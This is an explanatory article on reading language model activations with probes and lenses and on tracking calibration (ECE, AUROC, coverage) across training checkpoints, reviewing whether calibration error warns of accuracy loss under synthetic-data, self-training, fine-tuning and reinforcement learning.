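# Probing language models during training to detect correct and incorrect internal knowledge

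## What are internal knowledge states, probes and calibration?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Users see only the words it produces, but researchers who have the model's files can also record the intermediate numbers it computes. Probing is a family of methods for reading information out of those numbers. For instance, a probe might predict whether a statement the model has just processed is true, and it can do so even when the model would answer a question about it incorrectly.

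Probes could therefore be used to monitor training. Training changes a model continually, sometimes for the worse, and developers want to detect the damage before the model starts giving wrong answers. One measure they can use without looking inside the model is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is harder to determine whether probes give earlier or better information, and stating that question precisely requires a few terms.

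### From a question to an answer

The correct answer to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, but Sydney is a plausible wrong answer because it is larger and more famous. The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, at every token position. The activation at one position can draw on the activations at all earlier positions but none of the later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The information that the question is about Australia therefore has to move forward to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

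Each layer adds something to what is already there. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where the attention term brings in information from earlier positions and the feed-forward term further processes each position by itself. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

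$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, and the same device serves for the capital question. Suppose the last activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary holds just three cities. Canberra has the weights (1.5, 2), Sydney (1, 2) and Melbourne (0.5, 0). Multiplying and adding gives logits of 5, 4 and 1, and softmax turns these into probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The model answers Canberra. Its output margin, the difference between the logits of the two candidates, is 5 − 4 = 1. (The margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the denominator of the softmax cancels.)

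Real models do represent both candidates. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, collected 62 countries and US states, each with its capital and an incorrect city. In 42 of them, the incorrect city was the most populous one, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. They converted the activations of every layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last, and compared the probabilities of the first tokens of the two names. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the big city was more probable in the middle layers and the capital became more probable later. The big city was more probable throughout the much smaller GPT-2, and the capital was more probable throughout the very large Llama-3.1 405B. OLMo-2 and Llama both ended on the capital, so their final answers alone could not show that the big city had been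 more probable in OLMo-2's middle layers.

In this example, the relative strength of the two city answers changes from layer to layer during a single reading of the question. The relative strength of competing answers can also change over weeks of training, and researchers need saved copies of the model to track this.

### Training stages and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Laubrock describes two common forms: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers,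 a scoring rule rates them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Pretraining uses far more data than the stages that follow it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens of data chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a stage for long documents used another 50 or 100 billion. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning came after that.

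A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can ask the same model the same question at many points in training. *How2Everything* (2026) gives an example of such a series, using the earlier OLMo 2 models and a benchmark of how-to procedures. The model with 7 billion parameters (weights) scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 4.74 at step 93,000 and 10.43 at the last pretraining checkpoint. Its score rose to 22.29 after midtraining and to 27.36 after post-training, the stages that follow midtraining. The 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 6.39 to 5.96 over post-training. These scores measure only outputs, but activations from the same checkpoints can be used to plot a second curve for comparison.

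### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is a linear one. A researcher writes many statements with known labels, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (true) and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (false), and runs each through the model while its weights stay frozen. For each statement the researcher saves the activation at one layer, often at the last token. The labeled activations then serve as training data for a logistic regression:

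$$P(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $x$, and $b$ is an offset. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a simplified version that subtracts the average activation first and leaves out $b$. The vector $w$ then gives a direction through the origin, called a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

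A probe must be tested on statements that were not used to fit it. An activation can hold thousands of numbers, and a probe with that many free weights can fit a few hundred labels by chance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* sets aside 30% of each dataset for the test. Related items should also stay on the same side of the split. Laubrock keeps every text derived from one original in the same group, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognizing a topic. Choosing the layer also requires its own data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer on validation questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, then tests the probe on two other datasets without retraining.

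The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements receive probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones receive 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

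"Knowledge state" here means information that a readout can recover from a model's activations, with no claim about belief in the human sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational: a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In Laubrock's experiments, probes on six base models and their post-trained versions separated human-written German texts from AI-generated ones, while the models' answers to the same question did not. But a simple classifier that looked only at short word sequences also separated the texts, so the information was already in the input, and recovering it from the activations tells us little about how the model interprets it.

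The term "probing" can also be confusing because it has an older meaning. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) surveys research in which "knowledge probing" mostly means testing a model's outputs, by giving it a prompt such as "Dante was born in" and checking the word it supplies. From here on, "probe" means something that reads a model's activations.

### Confidence and calibration

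Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it chooses, which is 72% for Canberra in the toy example. Models can also state a confidence in words, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this stated confidence can differ from the probability.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers that are correct: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from that ideal. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

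$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points, and in this example the model is overconfident wherever the two differ. The ECE depends somewhat on the bin boundaries. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) prefer bins with equal numbers of answers, because a bin with few answers gives a noisy estimate.

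Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which calibration does not measure. AUROC measures discrimination for confidence just as it does for a probe. Lamb and colleagues use one incorrect and one correct answer to show that a model can have either property without the other. If the model gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated because half of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the ranking is no better than chance. If it gives the incorrect answer 0.9 and the correct one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is poor. The average confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.445 when both answers are in one bin.

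The same thing can happen between two checkpoints. Suppose that the 100 answers in the table have one confidence value per bin, and that further training raises the three values from 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 without changing any answer. Accuracy stays at 68%, and AUROC stays at 0.65 (counting ties as half) because the answers' order by confidence is the same, but ECE rises from 0.105 to 0.245. A monitor that tracked only ECE would raise an alarm, although the model had become no worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

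*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Mini had a competitive AUROC on medical questions about images, but its ECE was above 39 percentage points with every method of extracting confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale, while Lamb and colleagues insist on reporting calibration as well. Reporting both seems right for monitoring, since they respond to different kinds of change.

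Discrimination is also far from solved. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 for confidence signals on factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct answers.

### The central question

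Suppose a series of checkpoints all answer "Canberra," while errors in the training data slowly strengthen "Sydney." A researcher may be able to detect this change from the output margin while the answer is still correct. If the logits for the two answers move from 5 and 4 to 4.6 and 4.4, the lead of "Canberra" shrinks from 1 to 0.2. A probe provides an internal margin, which is the difference between the scores it gives to the correct and incorrect answers. This margin is useful only if it changes earlier, or more reliably, than measures taken from the outputs. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, suggested that such internal measurements might warn even earlier than expected calibration error (ECE), but left the test to future work.

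## Does calibration error rise before accuracy falls?

The claim that ECE gives early warning comes largely from the experiment that led Du and colleagues to suggest looking inside the model. They reported that ECE rose a full training round before accuracy fell. If that holds in general, a probe has to beat ECE to be worth using. But the experiment is hard to rely on because they reported two different accuracies for the most important condition. Later studies give stronger evidence that training can distort a model's confidence while its accuracy stays level. In several of them, accuracy never falls afterward, so it is unclear what the distortion would have warned of.

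### An apparent early warning

Du and colleagues used four models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data. They first fine-tuned each model on ordinary training data for a task, which they call external data. The fine-tuned model then wrote synthetic examples of the same kind, such as math problems with solutions, and the researchers deliberately left its mistakes in. They completed the first round by fine-tuning the model again on a mixture of both sources, in which 0 to 50% of the examples were synthetic. In a second or third round, the newest model wrote the synthetic examples.

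The five tasks covered commonsense questions, grade-school math problems (the GSM8K benchmark), factual questions, reading comprehension and programming. With up to 20% synthetic data, accuracy stayed close to the baseline. At 30%, accuracy fell on every task, and on GSM8K the smallest model lost 38% of its baseline accuracy while the largest lost 16%. Most of the roughly 300 training runs stopped after one round. About 60 continued past the first round, all with the 6.9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K or the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA.

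The early-warning claim rests on one series from those longer runs, GSM8K with 30% synthetic data:

| Round | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.08 | 24.1% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 18.9% |

After the first round, ECE had risen by 75%, while accuracy had fallen by 0.3 percentage points, or about 4 of the 1,319 test problems. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) had grown from 0.05 to 0.11. Accuracy fell clearly only in the second round.

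Du and colleagues derived an alarm rule from this pattern. Developers should investigate when ECE is more than 50% above its baseline, and expect an imminent loss of accuracy when it is more than 100% above. They report that a significant loss followed in the next round after 91% of the alarms at the 50% threshold (precision), and that an alarm preceded 87% of such losses (recall). The rule can only be tested on runs with a next round, so these percentages must come from the 60 or so longer runs, which covered six combinations of task and synthetic share. In the series above, ECE first rises more than 100% above its baseline in round two, when accuracy has already dropped. The other warning signs they tried did worse. The diversity of the model's outputs fell at the same time as accuracy, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, sometimes improved while performance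 got worse.

The bigger problem is that the 23.8% figure conflicts with three tables elsewhere in the paper, which compare synthetic shares, model sizes and tasks. All three include the same condition (the 6.9-billion-parameter model, GSM8K, 30% synthetic data, one round) but give an accuracy of 19.3%, from the same baseline of 24.1%. If 19.3% is correct, the model lost a fifth of its accuracy, about 63 test problems, in the same round in which ECE rose, so ECE did not rise first. One round would also have done nearly as much harm as three rounds do in the series above. Du and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also describe the size of the lead inconsistently, as "2-3 generations" in their summary of findings and one to two iterations in their conclusion. Rerunning the condition and taking both measures from the same models could settle the matter, but for now the paper's evidence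 that ECE rose is much stronger than its evidence that ECE rose before accuracy fell.

### The competing-patterns explanation

Du and colleagues attribute the early rise in ECE to competition between correct and incorrect patterns in the model. Synthetic data teaches the model some incorrect patterns, which at first are too weak to change its answers. Probability still shifts toward the incorrect answers, and they think this shift raises ECE. A second round strengthens the incorrect patterns enough to change some answers, and accuracy falls. This is why they suggest internal measurements, although their own measurements all came from the models' outputs.

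A small calculation shows that the explanation is less straightforward than it sounds. Suppose that on every question two answers lead, the correct one and one incorrect one, and that other answers share whatever probability is left. Let $a$ be the accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct answer is ahead. Now move a small amount of probability $d$ from the correct answer to the incorrect one on every question, small enough that the leader never changes. Where the model was right, its confidence falls by $d$. Where it was wrong, its confidence rises by $d$. The change in average confidence is therefore

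$$-a\,d + (1-a)\,d = d(1-2a)$$

Accuracy has not moved, so overconfidence changes by the same amount as average confidence. It rises if the model is right less than half the time and falls if the model is right more often. A shift of 0.05 raises overconfidence by about 0.026 on GSM8K, where baseline accuracy was 24%, and lowers it by about 0.008 on CommonsenseQA, where baseline accuracy was 58%.

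So the explanation fits GSM8K partly because the model's accuracy there was so low. If the explanation is right, early damage from competing patterns should make the model look less overconfident on a task with accuracy above 50%, which would be easy to check. ECE could still rise if the model started out well calibrated, because ECE also counts underconfidence. Du and colleagues ran CommonsenseQA through all three rounds but report calibration only for GSM8K. If overconfidence rose on both tasks, something other than a uniform shift from correct to incorrect answers must be raising it.

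This calculation is simplified, since a real shift would be larger on some questions than on others, and several incorrect answers might gain at once. Average confidence on GSM8K rose from about 0.29 to 0.35 in the first round, which would require a $d$ of about 0.11 if the shift were uniform. For almost no answers to flip, nearly every correct answer would need to have led by more than 0.22 beforehand. That is possible, but it is a strict condition. The reported numbers are easier to explain if most of the added confidence went to questions the model was already getting wrong. In that case, the rise in ECE is weak evidence about whether correct answers on other questions are close to flipping.

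The paper defines confidence as the highest probability over possible answers. This is easy to compute for a multiple-choice question, but a GSM8K answer is a worked solution of many tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE assumes one confidence score per prediction over a fixed set of classes, and that confidence is hard to define for free-form text.

In the two-answer model, discrimination behaves more consistently than overconfidence. At any accuracy, the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers narrows by $2d$, and AUROC either falls or stays the same. Researchers who suspect competing patterns should therefore measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Du and colleagues did not report this, but a later study of self-training did.

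### When only the temperature changes

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested whether calibration degrades before accuracy. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia and search questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds with three random seeds. After each round, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training pool. They used the probabilities of the option letters as the model's confidence. They first subtracted each letter's average score, because a model can favor one letter (or lean toward "yes") regardless of the question.

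Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, and the drop in AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704 is within noise. But the model became steadily more confident. To describe this, Sumit and colleagues separate discrimination from what they call temperature, a number $T$ that divides all the logits before softmax. In the earlier toy example, $T = 2$ lowers Canberra's probability from 72% to 57% without changing the order of the cities. A temperature below 1 would raise it. A model whose temperature has drifted is too sure or too unsure overall, and a developer can correct much of that afterward by rescaling the logits with a single number. Rescaling generally can't fix poor discrimination, which is a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

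Raw ECE rose by only 0.015 from its starting value of 0.391, despite the drift. The untouched model already had an average confidence of 0.963 while getting 57% of the questions right, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model first, with a temperature of about 10.5, and applied the same temperature to the model after five rounds. Measured this way, average confidence was 0.049 above accuracy after those rounds. They could undo most such drift without labeled answers by choosing a new temperature at which the model's average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one of the training variants they tried, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE after refitting the temperature on labeled answers.

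The ranking did get worse among the model's most confident answers. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or from about 104 correct answers out of 120 to 96. That loss would matter to someone who relies on those answers, and neither overall accuracy nor AUROC showed it clearly.

Why does a model become more confident when it trains on its own answers? One might think that repetition of its own opinions must entrench them, but Sumit and colleagues show that this does not follow. If the training examples are exact samples from the model's own distribution, the average update is zero:

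$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

To see how the cancellation works, suppose the model says Canberra 72% of the time and Sydney 28%. Training on "Canberra" raises Canberra's lead over Sydney by an amount proportional to 0.28, the probability Canberra still lacks. Training on "Sydney" lowers that lead by an amount proportional to 0.72. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the changes are proportional to 0.72 × 0.28 and −0.28 × 0.72, which cancel. Any single run will still wander because its samples are finite, but there is no systematic push toward confidence.

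The actual training loop broke this balance in two ways. It sampled answers with a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens that make up the last 5% of probability. Whenever the most likely token has at least 95%, the model picks it every time, and the rare alternatives that would have pulled its probability back down never appear in the training data. This applied to 73% of the steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforces itself. The loop also trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model toward whichever answer it happened to give.

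Sumit and colleagues removed these causes one at a time and tracked the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Under the standard loop, the model kept about 80% of its entropy from one round to the next. It kept 86% when they sampled without truncation and 94% when they trained on each answer once. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, although they ran that version with only one seed. The model's multiple-choice confidence still drifted, this time to 0.073 below accuracy, so steady entropy on its own answers did not guarantee steady calibration on other questions.

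The test of whether calibration degrades before accuracy was mostly inconclusive. It was written into the analysis code in advance, with a minimum effect of 0.02. One of the three seeds supported the claim that calibration degrades first. In the other two, the change in raw calibration was too small to count. Accuracy did not degrade in any run, so no loss of accuracy followed the change in calibration.

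### More confidence without incorrect data

The competing-patterns explanation requires errors in the training data, but overconfidence can arise without them. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures ranging from entirely new to entirely known material. On known material, test accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on new material accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the AUROC of the model's confidence was 0.77 after training on known material and 0.85 after training on new material. Calibration got worse even when only one example in five was known.

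This gives another possible reading of the synthetic-data experiment. Du and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline on the external data, then reused that data in every later mixture alongside examples the model had generated. Most of the training material was therefore familiar, and confidence might have risen even if every synthetic example had been correct. The obvious control is a model that goes through the same rounds without synthetic data. Du and colleagues trained models on 0% synthetic data but do not report how the ECE of those models changed.

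The self-training study makes it more plausible that familiar data plays a role, but cannot prove it. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's self-written answers with reference answers, their model moved in the opposite direction, ending with confidence 0.190 below accuracy on the calibrated scale. Raw ECE improved by 0.072. Their starting model had not been fine-tuned on those reference answers, whereas the Pythia baseline had.

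*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is sometimes cited for the same effect, is a study of self-improvement that mostly concerns long conversations rather than training. The researchers asked two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer exam questions, then criticize and revise their own answers over several rounds, without changing the models' weights. ECE rose over the rounds, and by the fifth the most confident answers were less accurate than at the start. With simple prompts, the accuracy of the weaker model, Llama 2, also declined, so calibration did not clearly worsen first. The researchers also fine-tuned both models. Llama 2 became more accurate and better calibrated, while the other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, got worse on both counts.

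### Coverage and sequential fine-tuning

The broadest evidence that confidence estimates degrade more than accuracy comes from *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), which fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sequences of tasks and retested them on earlier tasks after each new one. It measured accuracy, ECE and coverage. To measure coverage, the system returns every answer whose probability is above a cutoff, instead of a single answer. Developers choose the cutoff on held-out questions so that the returned set contains the correct answer 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of later questions for which the set contains the correct answer.

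Coverage can fall when accuracy does not. If the set includes only answers above a 10% probability cutoff, the model may rank a wrong answer first on some question but still include the correct one at 15%. If fine-tuning lowers the correct answer to 5%, it drops out of the set, but accuracy doesn't change because the model's top answer was already wrong.

Shihab and colleagues found that coverage fell on average about 3.4 times as much as accuracy across the seven classification scenarios. Llama 3 8B showed the widest gap, losing 31 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy over a sequence of six language tasks. The team also tested ten standard methods for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Each one protected accuracy, but coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points.

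They conclude that coverage can collapse before accuracy does. However, their ratio compares the size of the two losses at the end of a sequence, and the larger loss did not necessarily come first. If both measures start to decline at the same moment and one falls three times as fast, the faster one will reach any fixed threshold first.

Some of the stable accuracies are also less reassuring because a model that has not learned a task has almost no accuracy to lose. The largest single drop in coverage came from Pythia 1.4B on MNLI, a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, MNLI coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by two points. But accuracy had started at 0.30, about what guessing would achieve. On two other tasks in the same sequence, each with two labels, accuracy was 0.39 and 0.49, also no better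 than guessing. MNLI coverage then returned to 0.70 after the next round of fine-tuning, on an unrelated paraphrase task, which does not look like damage building toward a later failure.

Shihab and colleagues trace the problem to an outdated cutoff. When they refitted it after every task, with 200 held-out examples per task, the average coverage loss shrank from 20.6 points to 1.5. Refitting is useful for anyone who runs such a system, but it reveals less about what the model still knows, because lowering the cutoff to return more answers can always restore coverage. Even a model that guesses at random reaches 90% coverage if its answer sets are large enough.

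### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The evidence so far concerns fine-tuning. Theory suggests that calibration should behave differently at other stages of training, depending on what the objective rewards.

In pretraining, the penalty for each next token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this penalty should produce calibrated answers. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its average penalty by giving its favorite answer slightly less probability whenever it is 70% confident. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. It then assumes that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn, which seems reasonable, but the paper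 doesn't prove it.

To test this, they sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even models with under a billion parameters, but they were often miscalibrated on math when they reasoned step by step first. This is consistent with the theory, since a model cannot adjust its confidence in an answer it has not yet worked out. On a much smaller scale, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that ECE fell during pretraining in models trained on artificial grammars.

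The theorem is about calibration on a particular distribution of questions and answers, which matters when the training data contains errors. Suppose 30% of the texts a model learns from give Sydney as Australia's capital and the rest give Canberra. A model that fits this data perfectly will answer Canberra with 70% confidence. It is well calibrated with respect to the texts, but if every question is like this one, it is always right and its ECE against the truth is 0.30, all from underconfidence. The formula above gives the same result, since $d(1-2a) = -0.3$ when $a = 1$ and $d = 0.3$. Errors in pretraining data could therefore raise ECE by making a model underconfident, and an alarm triggered only by overconfidence would miss this.

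Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer with 1 and an incorrect one with 0, which gives the model no incentive to keep its probabilities calibrated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that a model that is unsure still does best by guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems and tested it on AIME, a competition for high-school students. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They worried that ECE might shrink just because accuracy was improving, so they counted only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

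Part of their explanation is that this kind of reward drives the model to put all its probability on a single correct response. They slightly overstate this in their proof, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses earns the same reward. Concentrating on one response is therefore only one optimum among many. But the reward doesn't discourage concentration, and their measurements suggest that it happens in practice.

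Calibration got worse during training that improved accuracy, so a developer who treated the change as an early warning of failure would have stopped a successful run. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern among three related models based on Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and its supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization, which was significantly miscalibrated.

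Whether this drift occurs depends on the reward. One alternative reward in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* scores both the model's answer and its stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) defines a range of reward schemes, some favoring overconfidence and others underconfidence. In experiments, models tended to drift in the direction their scheme favored. A change in ECE during reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the reward more than the model's knowledge.

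### What a calibration alarm can detect

ECE is good at detecting changes in how well a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy. This matters if anything downstream depends on those probabilities, such as a rule that sends doubtful answers to a human. ECE is much less reliable for predicting a loss of accuracy, because it can also rise when the training data is correct and familiar, when the temperature drifts, and when reinforcement learning is going well.

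Monitoring ECE can also miss real problems. Suppose a 50% rise in ECE triggers an investigation. The model that Sumit and colleagues started from had an ECE of 0.391, so the threshold would be about 0.59. But at the model's accuracy of 57%, ECE would reach only 0.43 even if the model put 100% confidence on every answer, so added confidence alone could not trigger an investigation. The mistakes that appeared among the model's most confident answers would not have triggered one either.

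A developer can fix some of this by calibrating the model once at the start, keeping that temperature fixed, and then tracking signed overconfidence, AUROC, and the accuracy of the most confident answers. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets up a related test on pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3, using those from the first 30% of training to fit and later ones to evaluate. Reports on new models rarely include such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3.

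Averages over many questions can also hide competition between two answers. If a model is right exactly half the time, $d(1-2a)$ is zero, so every correct answer can lose ground to its rival without any change in average confidence. The loss would still show in the output margin on each question. An internal margin might show it too, if there is a sound way to measure how strongly a model represents each answer.

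## How can the strength of a correct and an incorrect answer be measured inside a model?

A "stronger" incorrect answer inside a model could mean one that is easier to decode from the activations, takes up more of them, or has more effect on the output. Each of these needs a different method, and the methods can give conflicting results. Scores from different checkpoints may also be on different scales, which makes it harder to track changes during training.

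### Three meanings of strength

Decodability is how accurately a readout can recover an answer from the activations. Size is how much of the activation the answer accounts for. Influence is how much the output changes when a researcher removes or alters that part of the activation.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that size is a poor guide to what a network can do. They trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. They measured size as the share of the variation in the activations that a property explains:

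$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variation left after predicting the activations from } f}{\text{total variation in the activations}}$$

By the end of training, the networks output both properties perfectly on new inputs, but the easy property explained far more of the variation. Its component kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were learning the hard property. Properties learned earlier also tended to have larger components. If language models behave the same way, a fact from pretraining could have a larger component than an error from fine-tuning, even when the model can use both equally well.

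Decodability can also be misleading. In the same experiment, a linear readout could recover the easy property with at least 98% accuracy before any training. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) trained 12-layer models to compare and sort items. When the models answered directly, probes decoded the answer best near the output, but interventions had the most effect in layers 1 to 7. This is probably because the early layers hold the information needed to compute the answer, while the late layers hold the result.

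| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Output margin | Which answer the output favors, and by how much |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Decodability through the model's own output layer |
| Probes | Decodability |
| Difference-of-means direction | Size of the gap between true and false statements |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Size of a component |
| Ablation and activation patching | Influence |

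### The output margin as a baseline

Any internal measurement has to improve on the output margin, which is cheap and needs no training. If $h$ is the last activation and $w_c$ and $w_i$ are the output weights of the correct and incorrect answers, the margin is

$$m = h \cdot (w_c - w_i)$$

Training can change the margin by changing either the activation or the answers' weights. In the earlier toy example, the activation is (2, 1) and the margin is 1. If Canberra's weights move from (1.5, 2) to (1.2, 2), the margin drops to 0.4, even though the activation is unchanged.

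He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separate the two causes by swapping output layers between checkpoints. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B with its own output layer ranked the incorrect "is" above "are". Applying the final checkpoint's output layer to the same activation reversed the ranking. Without this swap, a shrinking output margin could therefore have either cause.

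### Reading earlier layers with a lens

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step before the output, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into logits. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's gives a margin at every layer. Hu and colleagues used this method to compare capitals and big cities layer by layer.

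The logit lens relies on earlier layers encoding information in the same form as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that they often don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from that of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

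Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues choose the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ so that the result is as close as possible to the model's final output. This training uses no labels for truth, so it does not reward the lens for finding information that the model does not use. However, the lens measures how far a layer has moved toward the model's final output, which may be wrong. It can still reveal a correct answer that later layers discard. When they gave three models prompts containing incorrectly solved examples, accuracy peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer.

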